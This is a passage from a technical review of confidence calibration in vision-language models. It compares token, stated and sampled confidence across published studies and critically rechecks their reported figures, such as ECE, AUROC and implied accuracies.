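That 0.18 also suggests that the scores are raw letter probabilities, because if they were rescaled to sum to 1 across the four options, the highest would be at least 0.25. Raw probabilities also reflect uncertainty about the answer's format, and a model that has never practised answering questions about images may put much of its probability on tokens other than the letters. Some of the underconfidence before tuning may therefore have little to do with the images.

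Small differences between the ECEs may also be due to chance. On RealworldQA, for example, all six accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests that the test had only about 100 questions.

### A language model that was already overconfident

LLaVA 1.5's language model, Vicuna 1.5, had already gone through instruction tuning on text before visual tuning, so these results need not conflict with the finding that post-training usually harms the calibration of text-only models. When Chen and colleagues tested Vicuna 13B on MMLU, without images, its mean confidence was 67% and its accuracy was 41%. The LLaVA comparison therefore measures the effect of a second round of instruction tuning on a model that was already overconfident on text.

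The Qwen pair is closer to a comparison of a base model with a tuned one, because Qwen-VL was built from the base model Qwen 7B. ECE fell on four datasets and rose on three, so the pair doesn't show the clear deterioration found in text-only models. But raw letter probabilities could obscure a deterioration, because they tend to understate a base model's confidence unless the prompt contains examples. A cleaner test would rescale the letter probabilities and compare one model before and after each training stage.

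Learning to process images had no consistent effect on calibration in text-only tasks. Chen and colleagues compared four vision-language models with the language models they were built on, using five text benchmarks. ECE fell in 13 of the 20 comparisons. It rose on four of the five benchmarks for LLaVA 13B but fell on all five for a LLaVA model based on Llama 2 Chat.

### Descriptions, noise and added text

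Chen and colleagues replaced images with GPT-4V's descriptions of them to compare the LLaVA models' confidence with images and with text. After the first training stage, the models were much more confident with the description than with the image. After visual instruction tuning, they were only slightly more confident with the description.

Chen and colleagues interpret this as greater uncertainty about images, which tuning reduces. They don't report accuracy for this test, so it is unclear whether that uncertainty is a fault. A description may also make a question easier by naming the relevant object and leaving out distractions, which would justify higher confidence.

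In another test, Chen and colleagues gave models an image and a text description of the same organism and asked about the organism's habits. They added different amounts of random noise to the image and supplied the description one sentence at a time. They measured token probabilities for multiple-choice questions and semantic entropy for open-ended ones. At each noise level, more text raised confidence and lowered semantic entropy. With noisier images, models started out less confident and gained confidence faster as text was added, but they sometimes remained less confident than with a clear image.

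Confidence thus changes in the right direction in response to information from both sources. The test doesn't show whether it changes by the right amount, since confidence can rise more than accuracy does.

### Answers that the question alone suggests

A token can have a high probability without any support from the image. A model asked the colour of a banana in a photo may answer "yellow" because bananas usually are. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that images raised LLaVA 1.5 7B's accuracy by only about five points, from 58.9% to 63.8%, on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions with images.

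One way to detect such answers is to run the model twice, once with the original image $I$ and once with a disturbed version $I'$, and to compare the two probability distributions. The usual measure is the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_k p(k \mid I, x)\,\ln\frac{p(k \mid I, x)}{p(k \mid I', x)}$$

Suppose that a model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.88 when most of the photo is masked. The table shows two possible results with the full photo:

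| Input | Yellow | Green | Brown | KL divergence from masked photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked photo | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.03 | – |
| Full photo, first case | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Full photo, second case | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.87 |

With the full photo, both answers have a confidence of 0.90 and an entropy of 0.38 (in natural logarithms), so neither score can be used to distinguish them. The KL divergence shows that only the second answer depends on the photo.

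An answer can be correct despite a low KL divergence, because the banana may well be yellow, or wrong despite a high one, because the model may have misread the photo. The result also depends on the kind of disturbance, and the test needs the model's full probability distribution, which commercial interfaces don't return.

The test becomes less sensitive in long replies. Once a model has written that the banana is green, it can easily predict the next mention of the banana's colour from the text, even with the photo masked. The later token has a low KL divergence, although the information originally came from the image.

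Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Language*, instead used accuracy to measure how much models depend on images and text. Inside the model, they replaced each token's feature vector with the nearest of 256 typical vectors, which removes fine detail but keeps the general category. They tested seven models on six tasks from BLINK, a multiple-choice benchmark of visual perception. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when they removed detail from the text that followed the image, but by only 6.5 points when they removed it from the image tokens. For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the drops were 27.2 and 1.4 points.

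This doesn't prove that the models rely on linguistic habits and ignore images. The text included the question and the answer options, which a model needs however well it uses the image. Paruchuri and colleagues also changed the two kinds of tokens at different layers. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, removing visual detail directly after the image encoder lowered the score by 22 points, so the early layers do need it. The drop was small in the middle of the model, possibly because earlier layers had already extracted what the task requires.

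### Separate confidence for seeing and reasoning

A wrong answer about an image can come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning about it. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, train models to state a confidence for each. The model first describes the image and states its visual confidence $c_v$, then reasons and states its reasoning confidence $c_r$, and finally answers. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean:

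$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_v\,c_r}{c_v + c_r}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value. With a visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9, it is 0.45, while the ordinary average would be 0.60.

Datasets supply the right answers, but not labels for whether the model's description of the image is correct. VL-Calibration therefore estimates visual certainty from token probabilities. It masks 80% of the image patches and calculates the average KL divergence $D$ over the tokens of the description. It also calculates the average token entropy $H$ with the original image. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

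$$S = \ln D - \ln H.$$

The score is high when the description depends on the image and the model doesn't split its probability between different words. In the banana example, the score is −4.9 for the first case and 1.6 for the second, although both have the same entropy.

After rescaling $S$ to a value $\tilde{S}$ between 0 and 1, training uses a reward that, apart from the weights of its terms, is

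$$R = o - (\Phi - o)^2 - (c_v - \tilde{S})^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first two terms are the reward from RLCR, the method of Damani and colleagues, and the last pulls the stated visual confidence towards the token-based estimate. When an answer is wrong, a further adjustment increases the penalty by up to 10% on description tokens with low visual certainty and reduces it by up to 10% on those with high certainty.

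The rescaling compares each description with the others in its training batch, so an average description gets a target of about 0.5 whether most of the batch is right or wrong. The model can learn from this target which descriptions are less certain than others, but not how often they are correct. Only the overall confidence has a target based on correctness.

The method was tested on 13 benchmarks, mostly of visual mathematics and reasoning. The table shows averages for Qwen3-VL 4B and adds the parts of the method one at a time:

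| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| RLCR, one stated confidence | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Two stated confidences, no visual target | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target from entropy only | 0.688 | 0.723 | 0.119 |
| Visual target from KL divergence only | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.124 |
| Visual target from both | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Full method | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

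Asking for two confidences had almost no effect until one of them had its own target. Entropy or KL divergence alone reduced the ECE about as much as using both, but using both ranked answers better. Xiao, Xu and Gan also report that training was unstable with only one of these two measures.

The drop in ECE from 0.421 to 0.098 probably overstates the improvement. On one geometry benchmark, the untrained model has an accuracy of 51%, an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.773. An ECE that high would require high confidence mainly on wrong answers and low confidence on right ones, which would push the AUROC far below 0.50. The comparison with RLCR, which had an ECE of 0.167, is more reliable. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the full method had an ECE of 0.071, compared with 0.171 for the strongest alternative.

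The token-based estimate predicts moderately well whether an image description is correct. Xiao, Xu and Gan had Gemini 3 Pro judge the correctness of 1,500 descriptions by the untrained 4B model, and the estimate separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.746.

The strongest evidence that training tied confidence to the image comes from removing the images from DynaMath, a set of visual mathematics problems. The average stated confidence was:

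| Model | With image | Without image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, untrained | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| RLCR | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| VL-Calibration | 0.83 | 0.22 |

The untrained model's stated confidence was still 70% on problems whose diagrams it had not received. VL-Calibration uses token probabilities to train a model's stated confidence. All of these figures measure stated confidence, so they don't show that the probability of the answer token becomes better calibrated.

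### Confidence on degraded images

In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues measured confidence from token probabilities as they gradually added noise to the parts of an image that contained the key evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but mean confidence barely changed.

Their score is the token confidence that Fu and colleagues use for reasoning traces, averaged over the whole reply. The paper's examples typically score 15 to 17. As with reasoning traces, the average may hide a loss of confidence in a few important words, in this case the ones that describe the image. The flat curve is therefore weaker evidence about the answer token than about the whole reply.

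Du and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on pairs of original and noisy images from 1,936 questions. Besides rewards for correct answers and the right format, the model received

$$\alpha \tanh\bigl(\beta\,(C - C')\bigr) + (2o - 1)\,c,$$

where $C$ and $C'$ are the confidences with the original and the noisy image, and $c$ is $C$ in normalised form. The first term rewards a drop in confidence when the image gets worse. The second rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones.

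The training made confidence respond more strongly to damaged images. On MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, the average changes in confidence relative to the original image were:

| Change to the image | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | −0.32 | −1.39 |
| Covered area | −0.24 | −1.13 |
| Different viewpoint | +0.09 | −1.29 |
| Mosaic | +0.11 | −0.86 |

Calibration hardly improved. On the original images, ECE fell from 0.646 to 0.622 and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.59. Accuracy on this benchmark rose from 23.0% to 26.4%, which lowers the maximum possible ECE from 0.77 to 0.74. If these accuracies are for the same replies as the ECE figures, ECE was about 84% of its maximum both before and after training.

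The form of the reward may explain this. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected value of the second term at confidence $c$ is $(2p-1)\,c$. At $p = 0.7$ this is $0.4c$, which is highest at full confidence rather than at 0.7, and below $p = 0.5$ it is highest at zero confidence. The reward therefore encourages extreme confidence, while the expected squared error in VL-Calibration is lowest when confidence matches the chance of being right.

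Du and colleagues also report an 8.8% gain in accuracy across four benchmarks for a larger system, which draws eight samples per question and has Gemini 2.5 Pro criticise and vote on the answers. On MathVision, this system reached 38.0% without the new training and 42.4% with it. Most of the gain therefore does not come from better calibration.

### Pruning image tokens

Calibration can also change when the weights stay the same but the model processes the image differently. LLaVA 1.5 turns every image into 576 tokens, far more than a typical question needs. Pruning speeds the model up by keeping only some of them. Tan and colleagues tested nine ways of selecting tokens on POPE, a benchmark of 9,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Confidence was the rescaled probability of "yes" or "no". These are some of the results for LLaVA 1.5 7B:

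| Selection method | Tokens kept | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 576 | 87.0% | 0.040 | 0.801 |
| Coverage | 128 | 87.0% | 0.017 | 0.814 |
| Coverage | 64 | 85.1% | 0.025 | 0.810 |
| Random | 64 | 79.5% | 0.071 | 0.773 |
| FastV | 128 | 77.8% | 0.146 | 0.715 |
| FastV | 64 | 71.1% | 0.214 | 0.674 |

Coverage selection chooses image tokens that together represent the whole image. FastV instead keeps the image tokens that receive the most attention from the last text token in an early layer of the language model. These tokens often resemble each other and can leave out a whole object.

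The loss of accuracy can't fully explain FastV's poor calibration. FastV with 192 tokens was slightly more accurate than random selection with 64 (81.4% vs. 79.5%), but it was worse calibrated (ECE of 0.109 vs. 0.071).

The main cause is missing evidence. Across seven of the methods, with 64 or 128 tokens left, pruning removed every token of the object being asked about in 4,557 cases. The model answered 17% of these correctly, compared with 59% when it had all the tokens. Its mean confidence was 0.82, almost the same as the 0.80 without pruning. In one example, a method closely related to FastV that ranks tokens by attention within the image encoder kept tokens covering only 3% of a large bus. The model answered with a confidence of 0.96 that there was no bus.

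Pruning leaves no gap or marker where tokens are missing, so the language model cannot distinguish an image whose bus tokens were pruned from an image without a bus. High confidence in answering "no" to whether there is a bus would be reasonable if the remaining tokens were the whole picture.

Tan and colleagues confirmed the cause by restoring up to eight tokens of the missing object. With FastV, accuracy on the affected questions rose from 5.0% to 64.6%, close to the 68.1% without pruning. Restoring the same number of other tokens left accuracy at 5.2%. They also ran the opposite test, removing the object's tokens from the coverage selection. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 33.1%, but mean confidence fell only from 0.87 to 0.78.

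Coverage selection doesn't improve ECE on every model and task. On GQA, a set of open questions about images, no pruning method was better calibrated at 64 tokens than the unpruned model. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, coverage selection left the ECE on POPE almost unchanged (0.084 compared with 0.082), while FastV raised it to 0.126. FastV had the highest ECE on both benchmarks in all four other models tested.

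When a model describes an image at length, it tends to leave out objects whose image tokens were pruned. With 64 image tokens kept, models using attention-based pruning mentioned 15% to 34% fewer objects than the unpruned model, while the share of invented objects stayed about the same. Token confidence can't reveal these omissions because it only scores the words the model writes.

If the pruned model's confidence still ranks answers well, it can show which questions need the full image. Tan and colleagues first answered each question with 64 image tokens, then answered it again with all 576 if confidence was below a threshold. They set the threshold on separate images so that, on average, at most 2% of answers would differ from the unpruned model's. With coverage selection, this method used 36% of the usual input tokens and made the model 2.3 times as fast on large batches. With FastV,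 it used 105%, because so many wrong answers had high confidence that the threshold had to be high enough to repeat most questions.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding aims to improve answers by comparing the model's logits with those from a deliberately weakened run. If $z$ is an option's normal logit and $z'$ its logit in the weakened run, the new logit is

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \alpha\,(z - z').$$

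The method favours options that depend on what the weakened run lacks. One version gives that run a noisy image, making the same comparison as the KL test. Paruchuri and colleagues instead move the text tokens' feature vectors partway towards the typical vectors from their dependence test.

The formula can correct an answer, but it can also raise confidence without changing the answer. Suppose there are two options, $\alpha$ is 1, and A leads B by 1.5 logits in the normal run and by 0.5 in the weakened one. A's new lead is $1.5 + (1.5 - 0.5) = 2.5$, which raises its probability from 0.82 to 0.92. If A led by 0.5 in the normal run and by 1.5 in the weakened one, its new lead would be −0.5, and the answer would change to B.

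With Qwen2.5-VL 7B on the six BLINK tasks, the method corrected 75 of 771 answers and made 50 right ones wrong, which raised accuracy by 3.2 points. ECE also rose, from 0.105 to 0.133. If the model was overconfident throughout, mean confidence must have risen by about 6 points, nearly twice as much as accuracy. In an earlier version of the experiment with slightly different settings, mean confidence rose by a similar amount, from 0.785 to 0.841.

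Applying the method only to the 25% of questions with the smallest margin between the top two options kept most of the benefit. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points and ECE by only 0.006, presumably because answers with a clear lead no longer received extra confidence. Paruchuri and colleagues chose the 25% share using the same questions, so the result needs confirmation on new ones. The accuracy gain also depends on the model, as Qwen3-VL 4B lost 6.8 points when the method was applied to all questions with the same settings.

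## Token confidence compared with stated and sampled confidence

Stated and sampled confidence need only the text of a model's replies. Researchers disagree about whether either is better than token confidence. The best-known result favours stated confidence for models trained with RLHF, but the probabilities in that comparison came from repeated sampling, not from logits. Three later studies mostly favour token confidence on questions about images.

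### Stated confidence in the chat models of 2023

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested five chat models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and SciQ, a set of science exam questions. The models gave short free-text answers, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each matched the reference answer. The simplest prompt for stated confidence asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that it was correct.

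The providers of most of these models didn't offer token probabilities. Tian and colleagues therefore sampled ten replies to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the most common answer. They call this the model's conditional probability, but it is sampled confidence. They estimated P(True) by sampling too. Actual log probabilities appear only in a separate comparison of Llama 2 70B before and after RLHF, which generally made them less well calibrated. The main results, shown here as ECE, therefore compare stated confidence with sampled confidence:

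| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

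Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons, often by a small margin. When the prompt asked for four guesses with a probability for each, stated confidence had a lower error than sampled confidence in 14 comparisons, and GPT-4's error fell to 0.056 on SciQ and 0.198 on TruthfulQA. Tian and colleagues relate this improvement to a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help.

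Sampling only ten replies makes a model look more confident than it is. If two answers are equally likely, the more frequent one will make up 62% of ten replies on average, and 59% of twenty. This bias is probably not the main cause of the overconfidence, because using twenty replies didn't noticeably improve GPT-3.5's calibration. The Claude models' default setting could also inflate sampled confidence, because it sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability. An answer whose first token had a probability of 0.7 could therefore appear in every reply and get a sampled confidence of 1.

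The evidence on ranking is weaker. Tian and colleagues measured a model's accuracy on the questions it was most confident about, averaged over all possible cutoffs. When the model gave a single guess, stated confidence did better than sampled confidence in four of ten comparisons on TriviaQA and SciQ. It did better in four of five on TruthfulQA, where repeated misconceptions put sampled confidence at a disadvantage.

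### The same answer in different prompts

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared stated confidence with actual token probabilities. They tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four text-only datasets. Each model gave an answer and a confidence in one reply, using the single-guess prompt of Tian and colleagues. Kim and Kang then computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, placing the same answer after different prompts. These are averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset:

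| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence, after the question and "Answer:" only | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence, in the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Token confidence thus ranked the answers worse than stated confidence after the bare question, but better in the original prompt. Its AUROC was higher in the original prompt than after the bare question in all 20 combinations. Its ECE was almost the same with both prompts, but the errors went in opposite directions. Average token confidence was 0.149 after the bare question, usually below accuracy, and 0.732 in the original prompt, always above accuracy. On each metric, changing the prompt clearly reversed which score was better in eight combinations.

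Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. When the prompt included this instruction but didn't ask for confidence, the difference in AUROC between stated and token confidence nearly disappeared. One likely reason is that a bare question doesn't ask for a short answer, so the token probabilities also reflect uncertainty about the answer's format.

It makes sense to read token confidence from the original prompt, because that is where the model chose its answer. Measured this way, token confidence was better on average by both metrics. Tian and colleagues used sampled confidence and mostly much larger models, so this result doesn't contradict theirs. Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate and found that stated confidence barely separated right answers from plausible wrong ones. It also tended to be higher for the model's own wrong answers, much like the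 ownership bias described earlier.

### All three scores on image questions

*Do LVLMs Know What They Know?* (Ding, Ni and Bi, 2025) compared all three kinds of confidence in three vision-language models. It used 500 or 550 questions from each of three datasets: Visual7W, which tests basic visual understanding, Dyn-VQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, and MMMU Pro, which covers expert knowledge in many subjects. Token confidence was based on the perplexity of the answer. Sampled confidence was the agreement of ten sampled replies with the model's most likely answer. Stated confidence was the model's statement of whether it was certain.

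The study doesn't report ECE. It turns each score into a yes or no and measures alignment, the share of questions on which the model is either confident and right or unconfident and wrong. Token and sampled confidence need a threshold for this, which Ding and colleagues fitted on separate questions. They also tried a version of stated confidence in which the model gave a number and a fitted threshold turned it into a yes or no:

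| Model and dataset | Stated, yes or no | Stated number, fitted threshold | Token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Dyn-VQA | 0.762 | 0.596 | 0.792 | 0.545 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, Visual7W | 0.584 | 0.582 | 0.602 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, MMMU Pro | 0.491 | 0.586 | 0.607 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, Dyn-VQA | 0.534 | 0.797 | 0.852 | 0.898 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B, Visual7W | 0.414 | 0.614 | 0.706 | 0.708 |
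| LLaVA 1.5 7B, MMMU Pro | 0.251 | 0.609 | 0.680 | 0.671 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 16B, Dyn-VQA | 0.653 | 0.691 | 0.793 | 0.803 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 16B, Visual7W | 0.282 | 0.606 | 0.628 | 0.646 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 16B, MMMU Pro | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.535 | 0.600 |

Token confidence beat the yes-or-no version of stated confidence in all nine cases, by an average of 22 points. Much of this lead came from the fitted threshold used with token confidence. When stated confidence also had a fitted threshold, token confidence was still ahead in every case, but by an average of 7 points.

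A score can have high alignment without being informative. When Ding and colleagues told LLaVA "I don't think your answer is right", it no longer expressed confidence in any of its answers. Its alignment then equalled its error rate, which was 0.900 on Dyn-VQA, 0.678 on MMMU Pro and 0.580 on Visual7W. Treating every answer as wrong would therefore have given higher alignment than token and sampled confidence on Dyn-VQA, and roughly the same alignment on MMMU Pro. For LLaVA, only the Visual7W results are good evidence that the scores can identify right answers.

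Sampled confidence was best in five of the nine cases, but for Qwen it was worse than token confidence on all three datasets. It also needs ten extra replies per question, while stated confidence adds only a few tokens.

A model's stated confidence also depends on when the model gives it. Qwen was confident and wrong on 67% of Dyn-VQA questions when it answered first and judged its answer in a second turn, but on only 14% when it gave the answer and the judgement together. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model treats its earlier answer as a sign that it knows the subject.

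### When stated confidence barely changes

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested Qwen2-VL 2B with four-option questions on 100 food photos, both in their original form and with damage such as blur, glare and low light. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions.

Token confidence, here the plain average of the answer's token probabilities, separated right from wrong answers much better in most conditions. On the original photos, its AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.49 for stated confidence. However, the model's accuracy there was 99%, so these figures depend on a single mistake. The conditions with more mistakes are more informative:

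| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Lowest resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Strongest glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Lowest light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

In the darkest photos, token confidence lost its advantage. Accuracy fell by 77 points, but average token confidence fell by 6 points and stated confidence by 3. Every other condition had at most 13 mistakes, so the AUROCs above 0.9 are based on few errors. Ferdous also used a single prompt for stated confidence, and its worked examples may have encouraged the model to repeat the same number. The other model in the study, SmolVLM, rarely stated a usable confidence. In a pilot with three prompts, only one of five attempts produced a readable number.

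Stated confidence may not depend on the reasoning before it, even when it is well calibrated. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports that the confidence stated by vision-language models changed little when parts of the reasoning were replaced, removed or contradicted by the model's own doubts. Some training methods that improved calibration made stated confidence even less sensitive to these changes. Xiao and colleagues showed with VL-Calibration that training can greatly reduce the ECE of stated confidence, but a low ECE doesn't establish that the model based its confidence on its reasoning about the image.

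### Seven models on six benchmarks

Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, made a broader comparison of token and stated confidence, using five open-weight vision-language models and two from OpenAI. The six benchmarks were all multiple-choice. For token confidence, they rescaled the probabilities of the option letters to sum to 1. For stated confidence, the model wrote a percentage for every option, and any missing value counted as 50%. The table shows ECE on three general benchmarks, with AUROC in brackets:

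| Model | MMBench, token | MMBench, stated | MMStar, token | MMStar, stated | ConBench, token | ConBench, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 0.051 (0.90) | 0.075 (0.75) | 0.171 (0.71) | 0.269 (0.55) | 0.141 (0.70) | 0.110 (0.63) |
| InternVL2.5 4B | 0.051 (0.89) | 0.110 (0.57) | 0.187 (0.67) | 0.270 (0.52) | 0.123 (0.82) | 0.139 (0.61) |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.056 (0.89) | 0.094 (0.73) | 0.201 (0.70) | 0.204 (0.64) | 0.160 (0.83) | 0.131 (0.65) |
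| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.044 (0.90) | 0.376 (0.46) | 0.123 (0.68) | 0.293 (0.44) | 0.093 (0.86) | 0.387 (0.36) |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 0.092 (0.86) | 0.122 (0.64) | 0.246 (0.61) | 0.466 (0.45) | 0.106 (0.81) | 0.203 (0.63) |
| GPT-4o | 0.076 (0.91) | 0.060 (0.70) | 0.284 (0.74) | 0.217 (0.59) | 0.123 (0.91) | 0.084 (0.78) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.134 (0.89) | 0.081 (0.78) | 0.437 (0.66) | 0.191 (0.62) | 0.197 (0.80) | 0.141 (0.65) |

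Token confidence ranked answers better in all 21 comparisons. It was also better calibrated in 13 of them, but never for the two OpenAI models. This fits the finding by Tian and colleagues that GPT models state fairly well-calibrated confidence. For GPT-4o on MMStar, stated confidence is the better choice for reading the number as the probability that an answer is correct, while token confidence is better for picking out doubtful answers.

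On ScienceQA and on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, token confidence was better by both measures for all five open-weight models. On MMMU-Pro, however, the AUROC of token confidence was 0.32 to 0.57 for MiniCPM, Qwen and the two InternVL models, while that of stated confidence was 0.58 to 0.78. Dang and colleagues attribute such failures to task difficulty. But difficulty alone should push AUROC towards 0.5, so a value of 0.32 may point to an error in how the scores were matched to the answers.

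Prompting for step-by-step reasoning lowered the ECE of Qwen2-VL 7B's stated confidence on MMBench from 0.168 to 0.070, but the AUROC was still only 0.54. The same prompt made MiniCPM's calibration worse.

### Checking the reported accuracies

Two of the most striking results look different alongside the models' accuracy. GPT-4o's token confidence had an ECE of 0.549 on AI2D, which Dang and colleagues take as evidence that calibration breaks down on complex tasks. They also report AUPRC, the area under a precision-recall curve, and AUPRC-N, a version normalised against random ranking. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the accuracy $a$, so the usual normalisation is

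$$\text{AUPRC-N} = \frac{\text{AUPRC} - a}{1 - a}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \frac{\text{AUPRC} - \text{AUPRC-N}}{1 - \text{AUPRC-N}}.$$

For GPT-4o on AI2D, the accuracy works out as

$$a = \frac{0.2368 - 0.0371}{1 - 0.0371} = 0.21,$$

which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The same calculation gives 27.5% for GPT-4o mini, but between 76% and 82% for the five much smaller open-weight models. The paper's appendix lists accuracies of 68% for GPT-4o and 72% for GPT-4o mini. A fault in labelling or parsing the OpenAI models' answers is therefore a more likely explanation than a collapse in calibration. Such a fault would also explain why their AUROCs on AI2D were close to 0.5.

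InternVL2.5 4B had the lowest ECE in the study, 0.0088 on ScienceQA, which Dang and colleagues present as a sign of honest confidence. Its accuracy was 99.35%, so giving every answer full confidence would have produced a lower ECE, 0.0065. That accuracy is consistent with 153 right answers out of 154, in which case the AUROC of 0.928 means only that the one wrong answer had lower confidence than 142 of the 153 right ones.

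The contrast for Qwen2.5-VL 7B on MMBench is also uncertain. The AUPRC figures for both token and stated confidence imply an accuracy of 88%, but the appendix gives 59%. If accuracy is 88%, overconfidence could contribute at most 0.12 to the ECE, while giving every answer the default confidence of 50% would produce an ECE of 0.378, close to the reported 0.376. If accuracy is 59%, overconfidence could explain the result, and the paper's histogram shows many wrong answers with very high stated confidence. Dang and colleagues don't report how often they used the default.

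The paper's definition may also put stated confidence at a disadvantage. It takes the option with the highest token probability as the model's answer and uses the percentage the model stated for that option. In one of the paper's examples, Georgia had the highest token score, but the model wrote South Carolina with a stated confidence of 99%. Under the paper's definition, the answer is Georgia with a stated confidence of 1%, although the user would have read South Carolina. The example also gives the four options token confidences of 90%, 10%, 80% and 5%, which can't be the rescaled probabilities because they sum to 185%.

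These problems make the exact size of token confidence's advantage unreliable. The general result on ranking is more reliable, because it appears in all seven models on three benchmarks and agrees with most of the comparisons by Ding and colleagues and by Ferdous.

### Combining token and stated confidence

If token and stated confidence make different mistakes, a combination could be better than either. Dang and colleagues first measure how closely the two agree. If $p$ is the token confidence in the answer and $s$ the stated confidence, their agreement is

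$$\kappa = e^{-(p-s)^2/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ sets how quickly agreement falls as the two move apart. They then compute five features for each answer:

- the log-odds of the token confidence, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$
- the log-odds of the stated confidence
- the log-odds of the agreement
- the margin between the two most likely options
- the entropy over all options, with its sign reversed so that a higher value means more certainty.

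A logistic regression combines the features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_5$ into one estimate of the probability that the answer is right:

$$\hat{q} = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_{j=1}^{5} w_j\,\phi_j\Bigr), \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

The weights and the constant $b$ come from questions with known answers. The weights can't be negative, so raising one feature never lowers the combined score if the others stay the same. This constraint makes the formula less likely to fit accidental patterns in a small dataset. But raising the stated confidence can still lower the combined score, because it also changes the agreement. If $p$ is 0.5 and $\tau$ is 0.1, raising $s$ from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 1.8 to the log-odds of the stated confidence but subtracts 3.6 from the log-odds of the agreement.

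The last step, mean alignment, adds the same amount to $b$ for every question until average confidence equals measured accuracy. For example, if two answers have scores of 0.90 and 0.70 but accuracy is 70%, the scores become 0.83 and 0.57. The order stays the same, so this step can't change AUROC. It needs a good estimate of accuracy, which the appendix recommends measuring on separate validation questions, because using the test questions would guarantee that average confidence matches test accuracy. If a model is less accurate on new questions than on the validation set, it will be overconfident again.

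The table compares the combined score with whichever single score was better on each metric:

| Model and benchmark | ECE, better single score | ECE, combined | AUROC, better single score | AUROC, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, MMBench | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4o, MMStar | 0.217 | 0.077 | 0.740 | 0.729 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision, MMStar | 0.246 | 0.140 | 0.611 | 0.566 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6, ConBench | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.702 | 0.746 |
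| InternVL3.5 8B, MMMU-Pro | 0.419 | 0.024 | 0.704 | 0.605 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision, ScienceQA | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.924 | 0.925 |

ECE usually fell, often by a lot, although it rose slightly for several models on ScienceQA, where it was already low. The effect on ranking was usually small and inconsistent. For the five open-weight models on the benchmarks other than MMMU-Pro, AUROC rose in 13 of 25 comparisons and fell in 10, and in 19 of the 25 it changed by less than one point. On MMMU-Pro, it fell by about 10 points or more for two of the models.

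Dang and colleagues compare their combined score with raw token and stated confidence, neither of which was fitted to known answers. A fairer comparison would fit the same logistic formula to token confidence alone. This would not change the ranking but could still reduce ECE considerably. Since adding stated confidence rarely improved the ranking by much, most of the gain in calibration probably came from the fitting.

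## Correcting miscalibrated token confidence

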